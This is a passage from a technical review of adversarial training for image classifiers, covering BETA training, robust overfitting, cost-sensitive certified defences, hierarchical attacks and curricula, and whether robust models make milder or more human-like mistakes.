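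The same thing can happen when one image has two equally bad adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that an update that makes the model less sensitive to one of them may make it more sensitive to the other. Latorre and colleagues therefore find several adversarial examples per image and combine their gradients into a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster early in training. However, ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

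### The term that two-level training leaves out

When the attacker and the model have different objectives, the shortcut has no such justification, even in theory. Let $L$ be the model's loss, and let $\delta^*(\theta)$ be the change that maximises the attacker's own objective, such as a margin. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,L(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*) + \left(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, \delta^*).$$

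The first term is the ordinary update with the attacker's change held fixed. The second measures how that change responds to the weights and how much the response affects the loss. The second term is zero in the min-max problem because $\delta^*$ maximizes $L$, but in the two-level problem $\delta^*$ maximizes a different function, and $L$ may slope steeply there. BETA training and the other forms of targeted adversarial training, including those that choose targets close in meaning to the true class, drop the second term.

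In the cat example, let the dog score be $0.6 + x_1 + w x_2$, where the weight $w$ is currently 0. The attack on dog ends at (0.5, 0). Since $x_2$ is zero there, a small change in $w$ has no direct effect on any score, and the ordinary update doesn't change $w$. But a higher $w$ would tilt the attack toward larger $x_2$, which also raises the truck score. The second term is about 0.096, so an update using the exact gradient would lower $w$.

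That wouldn't make the model more robust. The largest dog margin within the budget is $-0.4 + 0.5\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which is smallest when $w$ is 0. Lowering $w$ to −0.1 steers the attack away from truck, which reduces the loss at the attacked image from 0.845 to 0.837, but it also makes the dog error slightly easier to cause. The missing term is therefore part of the correct gradient for the stated problem, but including it isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that follows it can lower its loss partly by steering the attack.

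Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, propose a method for estimating the term when the model's trainer can see the attacker's changes but not the objective or procedure behind them. It compares the weights before and after the latest update. For each weight $j$, it takes the old weights, moves only weight $j$ to its new value and runs the attack again. If $s_j$ is the old value minus the new one, $\bar\delta_{\text{old}}$ is the attacker's change for the old weights and $\bar\delta_j$ is the change after moving weight $j$, then the estimated gradient for that weight is

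$$h_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} + \left\langle \frac{\bar\delta_{\text{old}} - \bar\delta_j}{s_j},\; \nabla_\delta L \right\rangle.$$

The fraction estimates how the attacker's change responds to weight $j$. The angle brackets mean that we multiply this fraction by the slope of the loss, pixel by pixel, and add up the results.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255, using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts as the test attack. They compared the method with three fast ones: FAST-AT, which uses single-step attacks; FAST-AT-GA, which refines FAST-AT; and FAST-BAT, a two-level method that replaces the attacker's objective with a linear approximation.

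| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| FAST-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| FAST-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| FAST-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

The method's clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than FAST-BAT's, and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points lower. These results provide little evidence about the missing term. The attacker maximized the same cross-entropy loss that the model minimized, and in a min-max problem like this the term should be zero if the attack is exact. Qiu and colleagues also don't report a run without the term, and their method used a different training attack and learning rate from the other methods.

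The amount of computation is also puzzling, because estimating the term for every weight takes one attack per weight, and this network has 11.17 million weights. At a thousandth of a second per attack, a single update of all the weights would take about three hours. The paper recommends the full method for problems with far fewer variables and leaves faster versions, such as sampling a few weights at a time, to future work. Its description of the adversarial-training experiment doesn't mention any such shortcut. The convergence proof also assumes that the attacker's change to the image varies smoothly with the weights, but when PGD uses sign steps, a small change in the weights tends to either leave the attacker's change to a pixel the same or make it jump.

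### Robust overfitting

The main practical benefit that Robey and colleagues claim for BETA training is that it prevents robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gave this name to a pattern in which a model keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. In standard training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

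A simple remedy is early stopping, in which researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, whose published error rate of 43.4% had also depended on stopping early. Of the other remedies they tried, including data augmentation and penalties on large weights, only extra unlabelled images sometimes did better than early stopping.

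Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the final one. APGD is a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its step size. The last two columns list the result for the best checkpoint first, followed by the result for the final checkpoint.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (best) | 10-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
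| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 46.74% → 39.90% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.85% → 42.31% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 49.08% → 41.12% | 45.00% → 42.90% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 44.02% → 43.22% | 41.44% → 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.96% → 48.67% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

Under 10-step PGD, the PGD-trained model lost 6.8 points of accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while the model trained with 10-step BETA lost 0.3. The PGD-trained model was 1.1 points ahead at the best checkpoint, but the two models were about even under APGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%. The BETA-trained model also had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy.

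At the last checkpoint, the PGD-trained model scored 42.6% under APGD but 39.9% under the supposedly weaker 10-step PGD, so APGD must have missed errors. A model's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its lowest score under any attack. When the paper's tests with 40-step PGD and BETA are included, the PGD-trained model's lowest scores are 43.6% at the best checkpoint and 39.5% at the last. For 10-step BETA training, they are 44.3% and 44.1%. BETA training therefore gains 4.7 points without early stopping but only 0.7 points with it, and the smaller gain is within the range of chance for 10,000 test images. PGD training with early stopping gives nearly the same robustness as BETA training for about an eighth of the gradient computations.

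Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective, but their measurements show only that it largely disappeared in their BETA runs. Robust overfitting is a gap in robust accuracy between training images and new ones. Proposition 1 concerns the search for errors on a single image, so it doesn't predict how large that gap will be. BETA training also differs from PGD training by using the margin instead of cross-entropy, a different optimiser, and nine random starting points instead of one, of which it keeps the strongest result. The paper doesn't test training against the best of nine untargeted attacks, or against a single attack on the largest margin, which would show whether the separate targets are responsible.

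### Keeping the easiest error

BETA training uses targets only to find the strongest untargeted attack. The attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the attack with the largest margin, which usually leads to a neighbouring class, as with ordinary PGD. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the attacks toward dog and truck both succeed, with margins of 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for truck. The model then trains only on the dog attack, even if mistaking a cat for a truck would be much worse. The method does not steer the model's mistakes toward a preferred class, and Robey and colleagues report only accuracy, not which classes the model confuses.

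## Making distant mistakes count for more: cost matrices and label trees

Mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one usually does far more harm than the reverse. A training method can account for such differences by weighting some errors more heavily in the loss, or by teaching the model broad groups before individual classes. Neither approach requires aiming each attack at one chosen class.

### A price for each mistake

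Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, use a cost matrix $C$. The entry $C_{cj}$ states how much it matters if an attacker makes the model classify an image of class $c$ as class $j$. An invented matrix for three classes might look like this:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 10 |
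| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost matrix need not be symmetric. In this example, misclassifying an animal as a truck has ten times the weight of confusing the two animals, and misclassifying a truck has zero weight.

The method doesn't train on attacked images. For each image $x$ and each costly class $j$, it computes a certified bound $U_j(x)$, a number that the margin of class $j$ cannot exceed anywhere within the perturbation budget. If the bound is negative, no permitted change can make the model predict $j$. PGD, which finds only local peaks, can't give such a guarantee. Training then minimises

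$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_c \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} C_{cj}\, e^{U_j(x_i)}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $N_c$ the number in class $c$. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The second penalises high bounds in proportion to their cost, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If every cost is 1, the logarithm is an upper limit on the cross-entropy loss that any attack within the budget could cause.

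In the earlier example of a cat image made of two numbers, the model is linear, so the bounds can be exact: 0.10 for dog and −0.50 for truck. With equal costs, an update lowers the dog bound with weight 0.41 and the truck bound with weight 0.22. With the costs in the table, the weights become 0.14 and 0.74. Training now mainly lowers the truck bound, even though dog is the only class the attacker can reach.

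### Computing a certified bound

Finding the exact largest margin can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, because the network's output bends at every ReLU unit. Zhang and Evans therefore use a relaxation that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018. It computes the range of inputs each unit can receive within the budget, then replaces the unit's bent line with the triangle that encloses it. For example, if a unit's input can lie between −1 and 2, the original unit outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the relaxed unit can output anything from 0 to 0.67.

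Every output of the real network is also a possible output of the relaxed one, so the relaxed network's largest margin is at least as large as the real network's. It is also much easier to bound. However, some images get no guarantee even though no attack on them would succeed.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the best current certified training methods combine certified bounds with losses on attacked images, but their models are still less accurate on unaltered images than adversarially trained ones.

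### What protecting some pairs costs

Zhang and Evans compared their models with one trained by Wong and Kolter's method to resist all errors equally. The budget was 0.2 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the result for equal protection first and for cost-sensitive training second. The last column counts only images from the classes that the task protects.

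| Protected change | Error on unaltered images | Images without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 3.39% → 3.00% | 10.08% → 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit to 1 | 3.39% → 3.29% | 2.23% → 0.14% |
| MNIST: the ten most vulnerable pairs | 3.39% → 3.34% | 11.14% → 7.02% |
| MNIST: odd digits to any other | 3.39% → 3.30% | 14.45% → 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: cat to plane | 31.80% → 28.63% | 9.30% → 2.60% |
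| CIFAR-10: dog to any other | 31.80% → 30.69% | 57.20% → 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: any animal to any vehicle | 31.80% → 26.65% | 16.67% → 7.42% |

The gains were largest when the matrix protected few pairs. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or improved, partly because Zhang and Evans chose $\alpha$ to give the best protection among models with an error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10. The equally protected model also had to resist all 90 possible changes of class and was trained without a separate loss on unaltered images.

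The more likely drawback is weaker protection for the other pairs, but Zhang and Evans give no total for these and plot errors pair by pair only for tasks with graded costs. A pair with zero cost adds nothing to the penalty, so it can gain robustness only as a side effect of protecting other pairs. That side effect may be small for pairs that have little in common, since an MNIST network without robust training had no guarantees for any pair.

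Training with a cost matrix but no certified bounds gave no guaranteed protection against attacks. In one MNIST task, misreading a digit as a higher one cost the square of the difference, as might suit a bank worried about forged cheques, and misreading it as a lower one cost 0.1. Cost-sensitive training on unaltered images reduced the average cost of ordinary mistakes from 0.054 to 0.016. But the total cost of the changes it could not rule out stayed at 85.197 per image, the highest possible value for that matrix. Certified training that treated all mistakes equally reduced this to 1.982, and certified training weighted by cost reduced it to 0.915.

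### Guarantees from random noise

The relaxation works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, get their guarantees from randomised smoothing instead, which works with larger ones. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If $p_A$ is the probability of that class under the noise and $p_j$ the probability of class $j$, then no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

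$$r_j = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right]$$

can make the smoothed classifier predict $j$. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An ordinary guarantee uses the most probable wrong class, but a cost-sensitive one needs to consider only the costly classes. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network predicts cat 70% of the time, dog 25% and truck 5%. The guaranteed radius is 0.30 against dog but 0.54 against truck.

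Xin and colleagues also train the network to enlarge these radii, with more weight on costly errors. On CIFAR-10, they measured the percentage of images in a sensitive class that had a guarantee at a radius of 0.5. When only one wrong class was costly, this was 58.0% for the best method without costs, 80.4% when sensitive images were given more weight, and 92.4% for the full method. When every wrong class was costly, the corresponding figures were 27.3%, 53.5% and 54.8%, so reweighting the images accounted for nearly all of the gain. Overall accuracy was about the same as without costs.

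They also tested Zhang and Evans's method on cat images with one costly wrong class and a radius of 0.25. The two methods gave guarantees for similar shares of images (92.4% for Zhang and Evans, 93.5% for Xin and colleagues), but overall accuracy was 61.2% for Zhang and Evans's method and 80.9% for Xin and colleagues'.

In a test on photographs of skin lesions, missing a malignant lesion was assigned ten times the cost of a false alarm. The new method recognised 41.3% of malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for the best method without costs, but it still missed more than half of them before any attack.

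### Attacks on near classes, far classes and parent groups

A cost matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 entries off the diagonal, too many to fill in by hand. A tree of categories can supply the distances instead. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) use iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species arranged by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The distance between two species is again the height of the lowest group that contains both, so it is 1 for species in the same genus, 3 for the same order but different families, and 7 for different kingdoms.

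They built three attacks, each with an adjustable height $h$. The near-class and far-class attacks use PGD to raise the loss

$$L_S = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}},$$

where $S$ contains only the wrong species at a distance of at most $h$ (near) or at least $h$ (far). The parent-group attack tries to move the image out of its group at height $h$. It gives each group the score of its highest-scoring species and raises the cross-entropy loss on the true group. None of the attacks picks a single target class. Each accepts a limited set of errors.

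The table shows their effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255. The attacks took 50 steps, with $h$ set to 3, the level of orders.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average distance, all mistakes | Average distance, mistakes caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | – |
| Untargeted PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| Near classes | 13.80% | 3.02 | 2.3 |
| Far classes | 15.07% | 3.33 | 3.8 |
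| Parent group | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 |

The last column follows from the others. Jeanneret and colleagues attack only images that the model classifies correctly, but they average the distance over all mistakes. Under PGD, the model had already made 78% of those mistakes before the attack, which hides most of the difference between the attacks. Without the earlier mistakes, the parent-group attack's errors were almost twice as distant as the near-class attack's, but there were fewer of them.

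### A curriculum from kingdoms to species

To reduce the number and severity of errors, Jeanneret and colleagues train the model in stages. It first learns to tell the three kingdoms apart, then the four phyla, and so on through classes, orders, families and genera to species. At each new level, each subgroup starts with a copy of its parent group's last-layer weights, and then the whole network trains on the new labels. Training on species starts after 35% of the steps. At every stage, the training attack is untargeted and raises the loss on the current level's labels.

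| Budget | Curriculum | Clean accuracy | Average distance | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | No | 31.40% | 3.21 | 12.33% | 3.20 |
| 4/255 | Yes | 32.84% | 3.04 | 13.36% | 3.06 |
| 6/255 | No | 24.87% | 3.44 | 7.13% | 3.44 |
| 6/255 | Yes | 27.19% | 3.28 | 8.32% | 3.29 |
| 8/255 | No | 19.65% | 3.76 | 4.31% | 3.71 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 23.29% | 3.49 | 6.07% | 3.49 |

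Karthik and colleagues found that adding mild mistakes can lower the average distance. That doesn't explain the drop here, because accuracy rose as severity fell. *Hier-COS* (2025) adds that such scores are hard to compare between different trees, so a fall of 0.14 here can't be compared with a result from ImageNet.

The improvement extended to the three new attacks. Averaged over budgets and heights, robust accuracy rose by 1.45 points under the near-class attack, 1.72 under the far-class attack and 1.91 under the parent-group attack. The average distance fell by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16. (The abstract gives an overall gain of 1.85 points in robust accuracy, but the mean of these three figures is 1.69.)

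The models in the table differed in more than the curriculum. Jeanneret and colleagues trained with a fast method that reuses each batch of images several times, and the curriculum models reused it eight times instead of six. The curriculum still helped in a separate comparison with identical settings, where it raised clean accuracy from 29.64% to 34.11% and accuracy under PGD from 11.07% to 12.15%, and lowered the average distance under attack from 3.25 to 3.01.

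However, the curriculum seems to improve recognition more than resistance to attack. In the matched comparison, the model without the curriculum kept 37% of its correct answers under attack, and the curriculum model kept 36%. Robust accuracy rose only because the curriculum model classified more unaltered images correctly. The mistakes caused by the attack became milder by about 0.15, compared with 0.27 for mistakes on unaltered images.

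### Separate networks for groups and classes

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) builds the groups into the model. One network predicts the superclass, and a separate network for each superclass predicts the class within it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the final prediction. Each network is adversarially trained separately, with untargeted attacks. The test attack targets each class outside the true superclass in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. On CIFAR-10, with animals and vehicles as the two superclasses and a budget of 8/255, the design raised accuracy under this attack from 72.0% to 79.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.3% to 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, with 200 attack steps, accuracy under attack rose only from 24.0% to 24.4%, a difference of four images out of 1,000, while clean accuracy fell from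 58.6% to 48.5%.

Ma and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training a single CIFAR-100 network on attacks toward random classes outside the true superclass. Under untargeted PGD, this network chose the right superclass for 40.8% of images, compared with 37.0% after ordinary adversarial training. But under the attack that tried every outside class, its accuracy was 21.0%, compared with 24.0%. As on ImageNet, a random target is probably seldom the easiest class to reach, here out of 95. Clean accuracy rose by six points, which also suggests that the training attacks were weaker.

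### Where to put the preference

A cost matrix in the loss gives the finest control, because it can protect one pair of classes in one direction only. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) treats the simplest case, a two-class task in which only one class needs a guarantee. But a preference in the loss is only as reliable as the attack or bound used in training. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for probability outside the true superclass to ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10. Superclass accuracy rose from 84.1% to 87.4% under untargeted PGD, but fell from 77.4% to 22.3% under the attack that targets every class outside the true superclass. Gradient masking could explain this drop. A certified bound would have avoided this mistake, because it covers every change within the budget.

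The curriculum puts the preference in the labels, which requires only a tree. A tree distance is the same in both directions, though, so it can't express that missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. The curriculum's last and longest stage also treats all wrong species equally, so any preference in the final model must be left over from earlier stages. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all levels in use throughout training. It fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against attacks that raise a weighted sum of the losses on classes and superclasses. With an attack budget of 1/255, clean accuracy averaged 62.1% and robust accuracy 44.3% over 15 datasets, each about half a point above the best earlier method. The method also changes how the model measures the distance between images and text, so the small gain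 may not come from the tree.

A preference for nearby mistakes can also be applied after training. Karthik and colleagues leave the network unchanged and predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a model gives truck a probability of 0.40, cat 0.35 and dog 0.25, and a mistake costs 1 between the animals and 2 between an animal and a truck. The expected costs are then 1.20 for truck, 1.05 for cat and 1.15 for dog, so the prediction changes from truck to cat. They prove that, with costs from a tree, the rule never changes a prediction whose probability exceeds one half, so it can't correct an attack that makes the model that confident in a distant class. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead relaxes the guarantee by certifying a broader group of classes for a pixel whose exact class it can't certify.

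An attacker's preference for certain mistakes determines which errors the model learns to resist in training or which errors a test reveals. Jeanneret and colleagues use their three attacks only for testing. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds class distances into the attacker's budget, so a change toward a nearby class uses up the budget faster and the model has to resist only smaller changes of that kind. Abreu and colleagues train the model against attacks aimed at classes close in meaning to the true one.

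## Targets close in meaning, followed by standard training

Abreu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented their method in 2022 at a workshop on trustworthy embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Such systems will meet conditions that nobody anticipated in training and will sometimes be wrong. The researchers wanted the mistakes to be milder, even if there were just as many. For example, mistaking a lion for a tiger is milder than mistaking it for a motorcycle.

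Aiming the training attacks at classes close in meaning did not achieve this by itself. The model that did best on heavily altered images had targeted adversarial training followed by standard training. No other model in the comparison was trained in two phases, so it's hard to tell whether the targets were responsible.

### Five possible targets for each class

For every CIFAR-100 class $y$, let $N(y)$ be the five classes closest to it in WordNet. The attacker draws its target at random from these five, so the two-level problem of targeted adversarial training becomes

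$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in N(y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y)\right], \qquad \delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t).$$

WordNet links each noun to a more general one, and a simple way to measure closeness is to count the links between two nouns. "Lion" and "tiger" both sit directly under "big cat", so they are two links apart. Here are the CIFAR-100 classes closest to lion by this count:

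| Class | Links from lion | Lowest shared category |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, leopard | 2 | Big cat |
| Bear | 4 | Carnivore |
| Wolf, fox, raccoon, otter, skunk | 5 | Carnivore |

The five targets for a lion would then be tiger, leopard, bear and two of the five tied classes. Over 200 epochs (passes through the training images), the attacker would push each lion photograph toward each target about 40 times.

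The targets don't quite match the superclasses that Abreu and colleagues also use to judge mistakes. A CIFAR-100 superclass has five members, so each class has only four others in its superclass, and at least one of its five targets always lies outside. The two measures of severity can also give different results. Mistaking a wolf for a fox is mild by WordNet distance, since the two are only two links apart, but severe by superclass, since CIFAR-100 puts wolves with the large carnivores and foxes with the medium-sized mammals.

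Closeness in meaning also differs from closeness in appearance. A dolphin looks more like a shark than like a beaver, but CIFAR-100 groups dolphins with beavers as aquatic mammals and sharks with fish. An untargeted attack on a dolphin image often pushes it toward "shark", because the model already gives that class some probability. An attacker who chooses targets using WordNet ignores the model's probabilities and pushes the image toward a related mammal, whether or not the perturbation budget is large enough to make the model predict that class.

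### The six models

Abreu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in six ways. The attacks in training were 10-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget.

1. Standard training on unaltered images.
2. Untargeted adversarial training.
3. Targeted adversarial training with a budget of 1.
4. Targeted adversarial training with a budget of 2.5.
5. Targeted adversarial training with split labels, which give half the weight to the true class and half to the target.
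6. Staged training, with 200 epochs of targeted adversarial training and then 100 epochs of standard training.

The staged model switches once. It does not alternate between attacked and unaltered images, and its last 100 epochs contain no attacks at all.

They raised the budget to 2.5 because targeted attacks with a budget of 1 seldom succeeded early in training. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 colour values. If the budget refers to values between 0 and 1, an attacker spreading its changes evenly would move each value by about 4.6 on the 0–255 scale with a budget of 1, and by about 11.5 with a budget of 2.5. The larger budget makes the targets easier to reach, but the fourth model therefore differs from the third in both the strength of the attack and how often it succeeds.

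The split label changes training much more than the target share that Laugros and colleagues used, which never exceeded 2.5%. Suppose an attack pushes a lion toward "tiger", and the model gives the altered image a probability of 0.70 for lion and 0.20 for tiger. With the hard label "lion", the update pushes the tiger score down with a weight of 0.20. With the split label, it pushes the tiger score up with a weight of 0.30 and the lion score down with a weight of 0.20, which moves the model toward giving the two classes equal probability.

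If the model can't detect the target in the altered pixels, the five random targets average to a label with 50% on lion and 10% on each of the five related classes. Training on this average label would teach the model that lions resemble tigers and leopards, even without the attack.

### Results under attack

The untargeted model made more severe mistakes by this measure than the standard model, even though untargeted training is the usual kind of adversarial training and should make a model more dependable.

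Targeted adversarial training did not fix the problem at either budget. Split labels helped slightly. The staged model made the mildest mistakes on heavily altered images, ahead of both the standard and untargeted models.

If a model's mistakes were random, about 4% of them would fall in the right superclass, because only 4 of the 99 wrong classes share a superclass with the true class. This is the chance baseline for the superclass measure.

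### Results on common corruptions

An attack looks for the most damaging change, but a robot is more likely to encounter fog, blur or a noisy camera. Abreu and colleagues therefore also measured mistake severity on images with common corruptions. CIFAR-100-C, the usual dataset for such tests, has 19 types of corruption at five levels of strength. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes them as 15 standard types and four extra ones for testing whether a method works beyond the standard set.

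At high levels of corruption, the staged model had the mildest mistakes on 9 of the 19 types, the untargeted model on 6 and the standard model on 4. At low levels, the standard model was best on 11 of the 19.

These counts only weakly support the staged model. If three equally good models shared 19 wins at random, a given model would get nine or more about 15% of the time. It would get 11 or more, as the standard model did at low levels, only about 2% of the time. Both percentages are too low because the types are not independent. Several are kinds of noise and several are kinds of blur, and a model that does well on one will probably do well on others of the same kind. The counts also ignore the size of each win, so nine narrow wins could matter less than four large ones.

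The one consistent finding is that standard training was hard to beat on nearly normal images, and the staged model did better only when an attack or corruption had badly degraded them.

### Robust and non-robust features

To explain this pattern, Abreu and colleagues draw on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. A feature here is any number that a model can compute from an image. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

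$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] > 0.$$

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has done its worst within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails the second test. Here is an invented example in which the attacker can shift either feature by 0.3:

| Feature | Value | Matches the label | Average of $y f$, unaltered | Average of $y f$, attacked |
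|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | +1 or −1 | 90% of images | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Faint texture | +0.1 or −0.1 | All images | 0.1 | −0.2 |

On unaltered images, the texture always predicts the class correctly and the shape does not, so a model with standard training will use the texture. But a small change reverses the texture, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it and rely on the shape. This is one reason adversarially trained models lose accuracy on unaltered images.

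Abreu and colleagues propose two hypotheses. The first is that targeted training brings related classes closer together inside the model. The second is that non-robust features help a model keep its mistakes close in meaning, so adversarial training of any kind loses some of that help by suppressing them. Together, these would explain why targeted training alone didn't help, since the gain from the targets would have been cancelled out by the loss of non-robust features. They would also explain the staged model's results, since 100 epochs on unaltered images would have let it recover those features while keeping some of the alignment from targeted training.

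The second hypothesis could be true, though it is surprising because non-robust features are usually thought to mean nothing to people. If all furry animals shared the faint texture in the example, a model that ignored it would more easily mistake a lion for a couch.

Standard-trained networks can make mild mistakes on ImageNet. When Ozbulak and colleagues tested altered photographs of dogs and other canines on a second network, 84.6% of those that fooled it were assigned to a different canine class. An even spread over the wrong classes would have given about 13%. For cats and other felines, which have only 13 classes, the share was 51.3%, compared with 1.2% for an even spread. These networks were free to use non-robust features, and their mistakes mostly stayed within the same animal group. But the photographs still showed recognisable dogs and cats, so ordinary visible features could equally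 explain this pattern.

### Do robust models make worse mistakes?

The finding that untargeted training makes mistakes more severe runs against the common expectation that adversarially trained models see more as humans do. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains the reason for this expectation. Image changes that fool a standard-trained model look like meaningless noise, whereas those that fool a robust model tend to add visible features of the wrong class. The paper also warns that most of the evidence consisted of such visualisations.

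Figures from Jeanneret and colleagues, whose curriculum moved from kingdoms to species, point the same way as the 2022 finding. Without the curriculum, their models made more severe mistakes on unaltered photographs as the training budget grew:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Average distance per mistake | Average distance per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.40% | 3.21 | 2.20 |
| 6/255 | 24.87% | 3.44 | 2.58 |
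| 8/255 | 19.65% | 3.76 | 3.02 |

The last column, which follows from the other two, helps rule out the explanation that the larger budget merely added bad mistakes to the existing ones. Between the first row and the last, the error rate rose by 11.75 points and the distance per image rose by 0.82. If the added mistakes alone accounted for the increase in distance, their average distance would have to be 7, the largest possible in this tree. The model's answers for photographs it was already getting wrong must also have moved further from the correct class.

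This is still indirect support. The comparison has no model with standard training, and Jeanneret and colleagues chose each model's settings separately for its robustness. A model with 20% accuracy on 1,010 species may also have learned less overall, including less about which species are related.

Some evidence from CIFAR-10 seems to suggest the opposite. In Li and Li's experiment, adversarial training protected much better against confusing cars with planes than against confusing dogs with cats. A model trained this way should make milder mistakes under attack. But Li and Li measured how often an attack could produce one chosen error, for two pairs of classes, rather than the average severity of all the model's errors. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, which allows few degrees of similarity between them.

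*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially trained ImageNet models "exhibit similar types of mistakes", although the adversarially trained ones made more of them on unaltered and corrupted images. These types seem to be kinds of image variation, such as unusual style or texture, so the result doesn't show how close in meaning the wrong class was to the right one.

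### Do robust models err as people do?

Another way to judge whether a model's mistakes are sensible is to compare them with human mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency for this purpose. It starts from how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong on the same image, then removes the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

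Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 76% of images, the error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.08/0.32, or 25%.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) applied the measure to ImageNet models, using images that other researchers had distorted, filtered or redrawn as sketches and silhouettes. For ResNet-50, error consistency with people rose from 17.9% after standard training to 23.9% after adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget and 24.7% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Adversarial training also made the model rely more on shape. On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, it chose the shape 17% of the time after standard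 training and about 44% after adversarial training, compared with 78% for people.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding, because error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong class the model chose. If a person mistakes a blurred bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, both are wrong on the same image, and their consistency goes up. Adversarial training could make a model fail on the images people find hard while also making its answers on those images stranger.

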